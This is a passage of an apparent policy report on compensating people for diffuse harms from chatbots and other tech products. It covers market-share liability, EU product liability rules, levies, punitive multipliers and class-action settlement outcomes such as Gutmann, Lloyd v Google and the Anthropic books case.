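Sometimes victims know what injured them but cannot find out who made it. American doctors prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women for about three decades to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters later developed a rare cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and by the time the daughters became ill, few could tell whose pills their mothers had taken.

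In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue a group of companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court made companies pay according to their share of the national market even if they had such proof.

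If a company sold 20% of the pills and 1,000 women each lost $1 million, the company pays each woman $200,000. Its total of $200 million is what it would have paid to fully compensate the 200 women harmed by its own pills. Unlike proportional payment for radiation, this method can fully compensate every victim, because the companies' shares add up to 100% and no money goes to people the drug did not harm.

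American courts have seldom extended the rule beyond DES. It worked there because the companies sold nearly the same drug, so a company's share of sales fairly measured its share of the harm. Chatbots differ in their safeguards, and a careful company with many users may cause less harm than a careless one with few. Most users also know which chatbot they used. The rule might suit fraud with cloned voices better, since the victim of a fake phone call cannot tell which program produced the voice. But nobody has reliable sales figures for voice tools that anyone can download, and a company that blocks most fraud would object to paying for harm caused by companies that do not.

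### What a scheme for chatbot injuries would need

Lawsuits over chatbots have so far relied on evidence about individuals. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, and in January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases brought by families. Long transcripts let these families argue that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. People without such transcripts may have only statistical evidence, which is still poor.

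In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate counts users in distress, but it doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed. Fang and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier users reported more loneliness and more dependence on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

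A British-style scheme would need at least three things that do not yet exist for chatbots.

**Exposure records.** Nuclear workers wear dosimeters, which measure the radiation they receive. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a record of how long someone used it, which version they used and what kinds of conversation they had. Companies hold much of this, but they may delete it. Pinks and Frusher, in *The Compensation Culture*, report that even the nuclear industry lost records in fires, floods and office moves, or stored them in formats that newer computers could not read. For some types of radiation worker, British law required employers to keep records for only two years.

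Claimants can lose a case because records are missing. British veterans of nuclear weapons tests sued their government, and in 2012 the Supreme Court blocked most of their claims. According to SHP Online, the court thought the veterans had struggled to produce convincing evidence of a high enough dose. The American rule about uncertainty would help such claimants. In one of the National Research Council's examples, two people had the same estimated dose, but only the one with the less certain estimate passed a test set at the 95th percentile. If AI companies had to pay under such a rule, they would lose money by keeping poor records.

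Researchers must know how many injuries would have occurred without the chatbot. The UK Health Security Agency runs a registry that links nuclear workers' radiation exposure to their later cancers and causes of death. A similar registry could link chatbot use to hospital records, with strict privacy rules. Comparing users with non-users would still be misleading if unhappy people are more likely to confide in a chatbot, and there will be fewer non-users to study as chatbot use spreads. Companies could provide better evidence by releasing new versions to a randomly chosen group of users first. If that group then has a higher injury rate than other users, the new version is the likely cause.

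The scheme depended on a risk model that both sides accepted. BNFL and the unions could rely on decades of research on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. A gray of radiation is also the same dose in 2026 as it was in 1982, whereas the risk from an hour with a chatbot may change with every update. Someone also has to agree to the model on behalf of the injured. Nuclear workers had unions that could check an employer's figures and threaten to go back to court, but chatbot users have no such organization.

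Until such a model exists, a simpler American approach may be more practical. The US Department of Justice pays uranium workers a flat $100,000 if they have a listed disease and worked long enough or received enough radiation, without calculating each worker's probability of causation. But such simple rules exclude some people they should cover. The National Research Council found in 2005 that the related program for people living near the test site paid residents of some counties while excluding others who had received much higher doses, including many in Idaho and Montana.

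### The EU's new rules on proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect even if the maker was not careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. People cannot claim for discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses by themselves, so the directive would not help SafeRent's rejected tenants or the passengers in São Paulo.

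Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
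- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut each presumption. Someone whose illness appears slowly can claim for up to 25 years after the product went on sale, compared with ten years for other injuries.

These rules should help a family that has transcripts but cannot explain how a model works. They do much less for the 130 people in the example. A 23% chance that the defect caused a person's injury is hard to call likely. If a court presumed causation anyway because the injury was typical of the defect, the company could answer that 100 of the 130 people would have been injured without the defect. If that answer failed, the company might have to compensate all 130 people in full, although the defect caused only 30 of the injuries. The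 directive makes the existing test easier to pass but does not introduce partial payment.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims based on a company's fault. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists the directive among the reforms that were never adopted. The directive's main presumption would have linked the company's fault to the AI system's output. Victims would still have had to prove that the output injured them, so people with a 23% probability of causation lost little when the Commission dropped it. The withdrawal mattered more to rejected job applicants and tenants, because the proposal could have covered discrimination.

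### Funds, levies and compulsory insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, but the Commission did not turn this into law. Tran argues that insurance can pay victims without first settling which company in a long supply chain was at fault. She also discusses shared compensation funds but does not propose a specific one. Insurance would help victims of a company like Clearview, which could not pay a large judgment. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the company has no legal duty to pay someone with a 23% probability of causation, the insurer won't pay that person either.

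A levy on an industry can have the same gap. Asbestos causes most cases of mesothelioma, a cancer, so British victims usually know what made them ill, but their old employer may have closed and its insurer may be impossible to trace. Since 2014, a levy on today's employers' liability insurers has funded a scheme to compensate these victims. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that the levy came to £28.6 million for 2024–25, and that the scheme paid about £304 million to more than 2,170 people in its first ten years, or about £140,000 each. The department's *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* puts the success rate at 68% of decided applications, six times that of the radiation scheme. The levy solves the problem of a missing defendant, as market-share liability did for DES, but it would not help people who cannot show what made them ill.

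Similarly, under the new EU directive, member states may use or create compensation schemes for victims of defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money, and the victim's injury must still have come from a defective product.

Vaccine injury programs, another of Tran's models, go further. The American program presumes that a vaccine caused a listed injury if the injury appears within a set time after vaccination, unless there is evidence of another cause. It charges a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine dose prevents. The table compares these designs for a person with a 23% probability of causation and no better evidence.

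| Design | What the injured person must show | Payment at 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Everything a court requires | Nothing |
| Levy for missing defendants | That the product caused the injury | Nothing |
| List of presumed injuries | A listed injury and enough exposure | The full award |
| British probability bands | Enough exposure to reach 20% | A quarter of the award |

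A list that paid all 130 people in full would cost $13 million for $3 million of harm. Paying each person a fixed $23,000 would cost about as much as proportional payment, without requiring anyone to calculate individual probabilities. A fixed payment looks like the best starting point for chatbot injuries, provided researchers can first establish that the rate has risen. People with strong individual evidence should keep the right to sue for more, as in the British scheme.

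Tran questions whether the public should pay for risks that private companies create when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly serve a public good. That is a good reason to charge the companies, but how the charge is divided among them also matters. Suppose two chatbots have ten million users each, and one causes 30 injuries a year while the other causes 10. An equal levy of 20 cents per user would raise the $4 million needed for compensation, but the safer company would pay for half of the harm, and neither would save much by improving its product. Charges of 30 cents and 10 cents would make each company pay for the injuries it caused. A regulator would need reliable injury rates for each product to set these charges, but it would not need to know which users the chatbots had injured.

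## Whether defendants pay less when victims cannot be identified

Charging each chatbot company according to its injury rate would make it pay for all the harm it causes, even if nobody could identify the people it injured. Lawsuits and settlements seldom make a company pay that much. Measuring the shortfall requires a standard for what a company should pay when many of its victims never collect anything.

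### The multiplier

A company deciding whether to repair a harmful system compares the cost of the repair with what it expects to pay if it does nothing. If it is certain to pay for all the harm, it will make any repair that costs less than the harm. If it has a good chance of not having to pay, it will skip some of those repairs.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that courts should ordinarily award more than the actual loss only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A law journal article, *Financial Economic Theory of Punitive Damages*, gives their rule as a formula:

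damages = harm × (1 / probability of having to pay)

*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) gives the example of a violation with a one in four chance of punishment. Under a rule that divides the harm by the chance of punishment, the penalty should be four times the harm.

When harm is diffuse, even a company that loses in court may pay for only a share of the harm. Suppose an app overcharges a million users by $10 each, and the company could have prevented this for $2 million. It has a 25% chance of having to pay, and only 5% of users would then claim their $10. Its expected payment is $125,000 (0.25 × 0.05 × $10 million), so it has no financial reason to spend $2 million on prevention. For the expected payment to equal the harm, each claimant would have to receive $800. A fixed payment of $40 million, however many people claimed, would have the same effect.

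Who receives the $40 million is a separate question from how much the defendant pays. Craswell notes that most differences between damages paid to victims and fines paid to the state do not change the deterrent effect. Posner (2013) applied similar reasoning in *Hughes v. Kore of Indiana Enterprise, Inc*, a dispute over cash machine fees. He let the class action continue although each person stood to gain only a few dollars, and suggested giving the money to a charity. A low claims rate therefore doesn't prove that a company paid little. Thomson Reuters, for example, paid $27.5 million even though 99.7% of the class received nothing.

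### When a multiplier is too large

Craswell shows that the formula can set damages too high. It treats the chance of punishment as fixed however badly a company behaves, but worse conduct is usually more likely to be punished. Suppose a pricing tool causes $6 million of harm, and its owner has a 25% chance of having to pay. A change to the software would cut the harm to $5 million and, because fewer people would complain, the chance of paying to 20%. If damages equal the harm, the change saves the company $500,000 in expected payments. Multiplying damages by four, as the formula requires for a 25% chance, raises the saving to $2 million, twice the harm that the change prevents. Doubling damages would make the saving equal to that harm.

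When victims are hard to identify, however, a company can also lower its chance of paying without reducing the harm, by keeping fewer records. A larger penalty gives it more reason to do so. The São Paulo court addressed this by requiring ViaQuatro to prove what its cameras had stored, and a multiplier probably won't work without a similar rule.

Damages can also be too high if a court underestimates the chance of punishment. If it assumes 25% when the true figure is 50%, it would award $40 million for $10 million of harm, and the company would expect to pay $20 million. The company might then spend $15 million to prevent the harm, or withdraw a useful product. Calandrillo (2012) supports extra damages to make up for escaped liability, but warns that enormous awards based only on how offensive the conduct was can have unintended effects, such as higher prices. Polinsky and Shavell add that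 shareholders and customers often bear the cost of punishing a corporation, while the employees responsible may escape.

Over-deterrence is a smaller risk when a company can easily tell what the law requires. As Craswell explains, even a huge penalty will not make a company too careful if it can be sure of avoiding the penalty by obeying a well-designed rule. A requirement to get consent before scanning faces comes fairly close to such a rule, but under a general duty to make a chatbot reasonably safe, a careful company could still lose a lawsuit.

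Bad publicity can partly replace a fine. In the app example, if exposure would also cost the company $8 million in lost business, the fixed payment needed to deter it falls from $40 million to $32 million. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of a critical report, before any court had ordered it to pay. But publicity depends on somebody noticing the harm, and it works best when the victims are also the customers. Clearview sells to police forces and SafeRent to landlords, so the people in their databases cannot punish them by withdrawing business.

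### The British rail fares that went unclaimed

Reversion is the most direct way for a company to save money when victims do not come forward. Justin Gutmann sued several British train companies in 2019 on behalf of passengers with London travelcards. He argued that the companies had not made "boundary fares" sufficiently available. These fares cover only the part of a journey outside the travelcard's zones, so passengers who bought an ordinary ticket paid twice for the part inside them.

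One defendant, Stagecoach South Western Trains, settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited and Another* (2025), Stagecoach made up to £25 million available for passengers and paid another £5.5 million for legal costs and distribution. Passengers had six months to claim. If they claimed less than £10.2 million, Gutmann could ask the tribunal to use the difference for his side's costs. Any other unclaimed money would revert to Stagecoach.

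About 1.4 million passengers may have been eligible. The administrator received 15,274 claims and accepted 7,290, worth £216,485, or about £30 each. The accepted claims amounted to 0.9% of the available money and came from about one in 190 potentially eligible passengers. Arnold & Porter's *The CAT's Thinking on Settlement Fund Distribution* (2025) points out that distributing the money cost considerably more than passengers claimed.

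The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order (Payment of Non-Ringfenced Costs)* (2025) divided the unclaimed money up to the £10.2 million limit. The table shows where the whole £25 million went.

| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stagecoach (never paid out) | £14.80 million | 59.2% |
| Solicitors and barristers | £4.48 million | 17.9% |
| Access to Justice Foundation, a charity | £3.78 million | 15.1% |
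| Woodsford, which funded the lawsuit | £1.29 million | 5.2% |
| Insurers of the claimants' legal risks | £0.43 million | 1.7% |
| Passengers | £0.22 million | 0.9% |

Gutmann's side had tried to increase the number of claims by relaunching the website, no longer asking for proof of residence, and advertising on the London Underground. Gutmann blamed the low response on fear of scams, unfamiliarity with such settlements, and the difficulty of remembering train journeys from before August 2017.

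The settlement also gave the lawyers and the funder a reason to hope for few claims, because below £10.2 million, every pound paid to a passenger left one pound less for their costs. Legal Futures' *Lobby group to intervene on distribution of £10m in unclaimed damages* quotes the tribunal's concern about rewards that are "inversely proportional to the take up they achieve in practice". There is no evidence that the lawyers discouraged claims, and the tribunal found that nobody had behaved improperly.

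Under British law, if the tribunal awards damages after a trial to a class whose members did not have to sign up, unclaimed money must go to a charity or toward the claimants' legal costs rather than back to the defendant. A settlement can provide otherwise. According to Monckton Chambers' *First CAT Post-Distribution Decision* (2025), the tribunal had held that it had no power to order a charitable payment as part of a settlement, so the foundation got its money only because the lawyers, funder and insurers agreed. The funder and insurers wanted Stagecoach to pay half of that money. Brick Court Chambers' *Don't go changing* (2025) reports that the tribunal refused because this would in effect have rewritten the settlement.

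It is less clear that Stagecoach paid too little. It paid £15.7 million in all, about 40% of what Gutmann's own expert had estimated the claim was worth before interest (£39 million). In October 2025, after a trial, the tribunal ruled that the other train companies had not abused their position, so Stagecoach may have settled a claim it would have won. Stagecoach is also unlikely to have agreed to pay a fixed £25 million, since the tribunal doubted from the start that claims would exceed £10.2 million. Reversion may mainly have made the settlement look larger than it was.

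A contributor to the law journal Judicature defended American settlements that pay only for claims filed, calling them "a matter of necessity" for small purchases without receipts. But a common fund can also accept undocumented claims, as the second Google search-term settlement did, without returning unclaimed money to the company. Such returns are supposed to be rare in the United States. Judge Forrest's dissent in the Google location case cites earlier rulings that allow them only "in exceptional circumstances" (Clifton and Forrest).

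### Lloyd and Prismall: four million users and no case

A company saves even more if the victims cannot sue together and each claim is too small to bring alone. Outside competition law, the UK has no statute that creates class actions. Richard Lloyd instead used an old procedure that lets one person represent everyone with the "same interest" in a claim. He sued Google for secretly tracking about four million iPhone users in England and Wales in 2011 and 2012 by bypassing Safari's privacy settings. He suggested £750 for each user, or about £3 billion in total.

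In *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously stopped the case because the data protection law then in force gave compensation only for financial loss, other material damage or distress, not for loss of control of one's data alone. Lloyd would also have had to show what Google had unlawfully done with each person's data. He had proposed the same sum for everyone to avoid four million separate inquiries.

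Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, said that Lloyd could have asked the court to decide only whether Google had broken the law. Users could then have relied on that ruling in individual claims. But nobody would have funded such a case, because the ruling would have produced no money and the individual claims would have required proof of each person's loss.

Andrew Prismall tried a different legal route, suing for misuse of private information on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. A London hospital trust had given their identifiable medical records to DeepMind, Google's AI company, which used them to develop an app for detecting kidney injury. Prismall sought damages for loss of control. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024), every patient had to have the same interest, so the judge considered the weakest case in the group, that of a patient who had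 visited the hospital once about nothing sensitive and had not been upset by the transfer. Some patients might also have posted about their visits on social media. A patient in the weakest position had no realistic chance of winning, so the whole claim failed. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

The records in *Prismall* identified the patients, but the court had no common way to measure how the transfer had affected each of them. Patients with highly sensitive records can still sue individually, but a group claim that covered them had to be valued as if their records were trivial.

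The passengers' claim in Gutmann got further than the iPhone users' claim against Google because competition law allows a tribunal to award one total sum for a whole class. If data protection law had allowed this too, an award of £10 for each iPhone user would have cost Google £40 million.

### Must American courts know who is in the class?

American courts disagree about ascertainability, the requirement that a class have clear enough boundaries for a court to tell who belongs to it. Gibson Dunn's *Class Actions 2025 Fourth Quarter Update* (2026) divides the federal appeals courts into three camps:

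- **The Ninth Circuit** has no separate ascertainability requirement.
- **Most other circuits that have ruled on the issue** require a clear and objective definition. Plaintiffs do not have to prove in advance that they can find every member.
- **The Third Circuit**, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, also requires a reliable and practical way to identify the members from objective evidence.

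When victims cannot be identified, a company may face no serious claim at all. Reed Smith's *Third Circuit reaffirms that method matters* (2025) describes a case against the restaurant chain Chipotle, brought by two customers who paid cash and did not get all their change because some Pennsylvania restaurants had no coins. In June 2025, the Third Circuit refused to let them represent other customers because they had no reliable way to identify who had been short-changed. Sworn statements without supporting evidence were not enough. Hardly anyone will sue on their own over a few cents, so the restaurants could keep the money.

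The Third Circuit has defended its ascertainability requirement as fair and efficient. It reasoned that class members need proper notice, defendants are entitled to know who is bound by a judgment, and courts should not have to investigate each person's membership (Inside Class Actions, *Third Circuit Defends Ascertainability Requirement in Affirming Denial of Class Certification*, 2023). Sanders (2023), in *Administrative Feasibility Redux*, calls the requirement unusually strict and points out that it does not appear in the text of the federal rules. The fairness argument is also weaker when the defendant owes a fixed total. Chipotle would then owe the same amount whichever customers collected the money, and only real victims would lose from false claims.

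Other courts have not followed the Third Circuit. In *Cline v. Sunoco* (2025), the Tenth Circuit allowed a class action over late royalty payments to proceed although the company's records could not identify every class member, requiring only "reasonable—but not perfect—accuracy". *Tenth Circuit Emphasizes Prior Holding That Ascertainability Does Not Require Administrative Feasibility* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) reports that the court confirmed this position in spring 2026. But in January the Ninth Circuit raised a different barrier: plaintiffs must now offer some evidence before trial that absent class members were injured, though it can be circumstantial.

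The Safari case shows the combined effect of such rules. The Delaware court, which is in the Third Circuit, refused to certify the American class in August 2026, after the British Supreme Court had already stopped Lloyd's claim over the same tracking. Google did pay the FTC a $22.5 million penalty in 2012 and a group of American states $17 million a year later. Unless the Delaware ruling is reversed, those payments may be most of what the tracking costs Google.

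### From 12 cents to $3,109

Uncertainty about whether a judge will certify the class can also lower the amount of a settlement. Suppose a company would owe $100 million if it lost at trial, and has a 50% chance of losing. If a judge is 90% likely to certify the class, the claim is worth about $45 million. If the members are hard to identify and the chance of certification falls to 20%, the claim is worth $10 million. The company can offer the smaller sum even though its conduct and the harm are the same.

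The table shows each fund, before fees, divided by the number of class members, loans or works. The last column shows whether the company or the lawyers had a usable list.

| Case | Fund | Class size | Per member, loan or work | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search terms, 2023 | $23 million | 193 million | $0.12 | No |
| Google Street View | $13 million | 60 million | $0.22 | No |
| Google location history | $62 million | 247.7 million | $0.25 | No, according to Google |
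| Clearview (vacated) | $51.75 million, estimated | Perhaps 200 million | $0.26 | No |
| Thomson Reuters | $27.5 million | 40 million | $0.69 | No |
| Facebook tracking | $90 million | 120 million | $0.75 | Yes |
| Facebook Beacon | $9.5 million | 3.6 million | $2.64 | Yes |
| Facebook face recognition | $650 million | 6.9 million | $94 | Yes |
| Ally car loans | $80 million | 235,000 loans | $340 | Yes, without ethnicity |
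| Anthropic books | $1.5 billion | 482,460 works | $3,109 | Built from registers |

Class size fits the settlement figures better than whether victims could be identified. Every class of 40 million people or more received less than a dollar per member, and every smaller class received more than two. The five cases without a list all brought in less than a dollar per person, which is consistent with defendants paying less when victims cannot be identified, but the Facebook tracking class got only 75 cents per person although Facebook had its users' accounts. Part of the class-size pattern is arithmetic, because a fund divided among more people gives each person less. Still, if settlements grew in proportion to the number of victims, the amount per person would not fall so steeply.

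The losses also differed. A driver who paid $300 too much in interest should get more than someone whose search terms reached another website, whether or not anyone can identify either of them. Without a good estimate of the loss in each case, the table cannot show which company paid too little.

### Statutory damages, weak claims and the ability to pay

Statutory damages could also explain why some defendants paid more, since they made $3,109 per book possible and gave Facebook a reason to pay $650 million in Illinois. But some of the cases in which defendants paid the least also involved laws with fixed damages. The federal law behind the search-term case sets a minimum of $1,000 per person, although courts disagree about whether victims must first prove an actual loss. The wiretapping law in the Street View case can allow $10,000 or more, and the video rental law in the Beacon case allows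 $2,500. Per user, the Beacon fund came to about 0.1% of that $2,500, while Facebook's face recognition fund came to about 9% of the $1,000 minimum in Illinois.

Courts are unlikely to enforce such sums in full for a huge class. According to the Northern District of California, the lawyers in the search-term case argued that any meaningful award per person would lead to a total "far exceeding the value of Google". This was an exaggeration, since even $1,000 each would have come to $193 billion, when Google's parent company was worth about $1.7 trillion. At $10 each, the award would have cost $1.93 billion, or 84 times the settlement.

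The strength of the claim also affects how much defendants pay, partly independently of whether anyone can find the victims. The search-term fund rose from $8.5 million to $23 million after the plaintiffs fixed defects in their state-law claims, although the class was no easier to identify. The plaintiffs' lawyers still admitted that the injury was legally unproven and hard to value. Anthropic, in contrast, settled after a court ruled against it over its pirated copies and a trial was approaching.

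Companies argue that defendants can also pay too much to settle weak claims. *Aggregation as Disempowerment*, a law review article, quotes the Supreme Court's warning that even a small chance of ruin will pressure defendants into "settling questionable claims". A company with a 2% chance of losing $3 billion has an expected loss of $60 million, but might pay more than that to remove the risk. Courts do not always accept this argument. Gibson Dunn reports that when the insurer Humana complained of such pressure in 2025, the Sixth Circuit faulted it for offering no financial data to show that the potential damages would hurt it.

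Clearview's low figure can be explained by its inability to pay, since even the proposed 23% stake in the company came to cents per person. Inability to pay cannot explain the Google cases, because the $62 million location settlement equaled less than two hours of its parent company's 2023 revenue of about $307 billion.

These explanations are partly tied to whether victims can be identified. Anthropic and Facebook, in the face recognition case, settled after courts had certified the classes against them, so both faced a real prospect of a trial over the whole class. Official registers of books had made certification possible in the Anthropic case. In the search-term and location cases, courts certified the classes only for settlement. Google knew that if the talks failed, the plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge that 193 million or 247.7 million people could sue together.

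The Anthropic case is the closest comparison of victims with and without a usable record, because the company and the conduct were the same. Owners of listed books received a fund of $3,109 per work, while owners of unlisted books have so far received nothing. But many of the unlisted books also lacked the registration needed for statutory damages, so the comparison doesn't show whether their owners received nothing because the record was missing or because their claims were weaker.

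Dish and Ally show that defendants do not necessarily pay less when victims cannot be identified. Dish owed a fixed sum for each illegal call, including calls to thousands of people whom the records did not name. Ally paid more than the regulators' minimum estimate of the overcharges, although nobody knew any borrower's ethnicity for certain. In both cases, the total was based on the company's own count of calls or loans, not on the number of victims who came forward. The state settlements with Google over location tracking also suggest this, since they totaled ten times the class fund, though they covered broader complaints.

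These cases are good evidence that reversion and failed class actions can save companies money. The evidence that unidentifiable victims lower settlement amounts is weaker. Any such reduction probably occurs mainly because a legally weak class makes a trial less likely, but its size is unknown. Measuring it would require a large sample of settlements with comparable claims and losses.

### Do settlements change what companies do?

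Deterrence depends on companies responding to expected payments, and the evidence that they do is limited. In a 1998 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that do not. He found no sign that the damages improved companies' environmental or product safety. But most large companies operate in many states, so the threat of an award in one state may affect their conduct everywhere, which would hide the effect. The study also concerned physical dangers, not privacy or unfair pricing.

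No similar study of settlements for diffuse AI or privacy harms appears to exist, and individual cases differ. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, about eight months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement. Regulators and journalists had also criticized the system, so the payment may not have been decisive. Clearview's database kept growing while the company faced lawsuits and European fines, most of which it expected never to pay in full.

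Google has been sued repeatedly over Street View, search terms, Safari and location tracking, and any settlements were worth cents per person. The repeated lawsuits may mean the payments were too small to make Google more careful. They may also simply reflect that a company with billions of users is sued often. Several of the disputed practices began before Google had paid for any of them, so the later settlements could not have prevented them.

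Illinois may offer a better test, because a 2024 amendment to its biometric privacy law sharply reduced what some companies could owe for repeatedly scanning the same person. Researchers could compare how often companies scanned faces without consent before and after the amendment, both in Illinois and in states whose laws did not change. If such scanning rose only in Illinois, that would be fairly strong evidence that expected payments affect how companies treat people they may never be able to identify.
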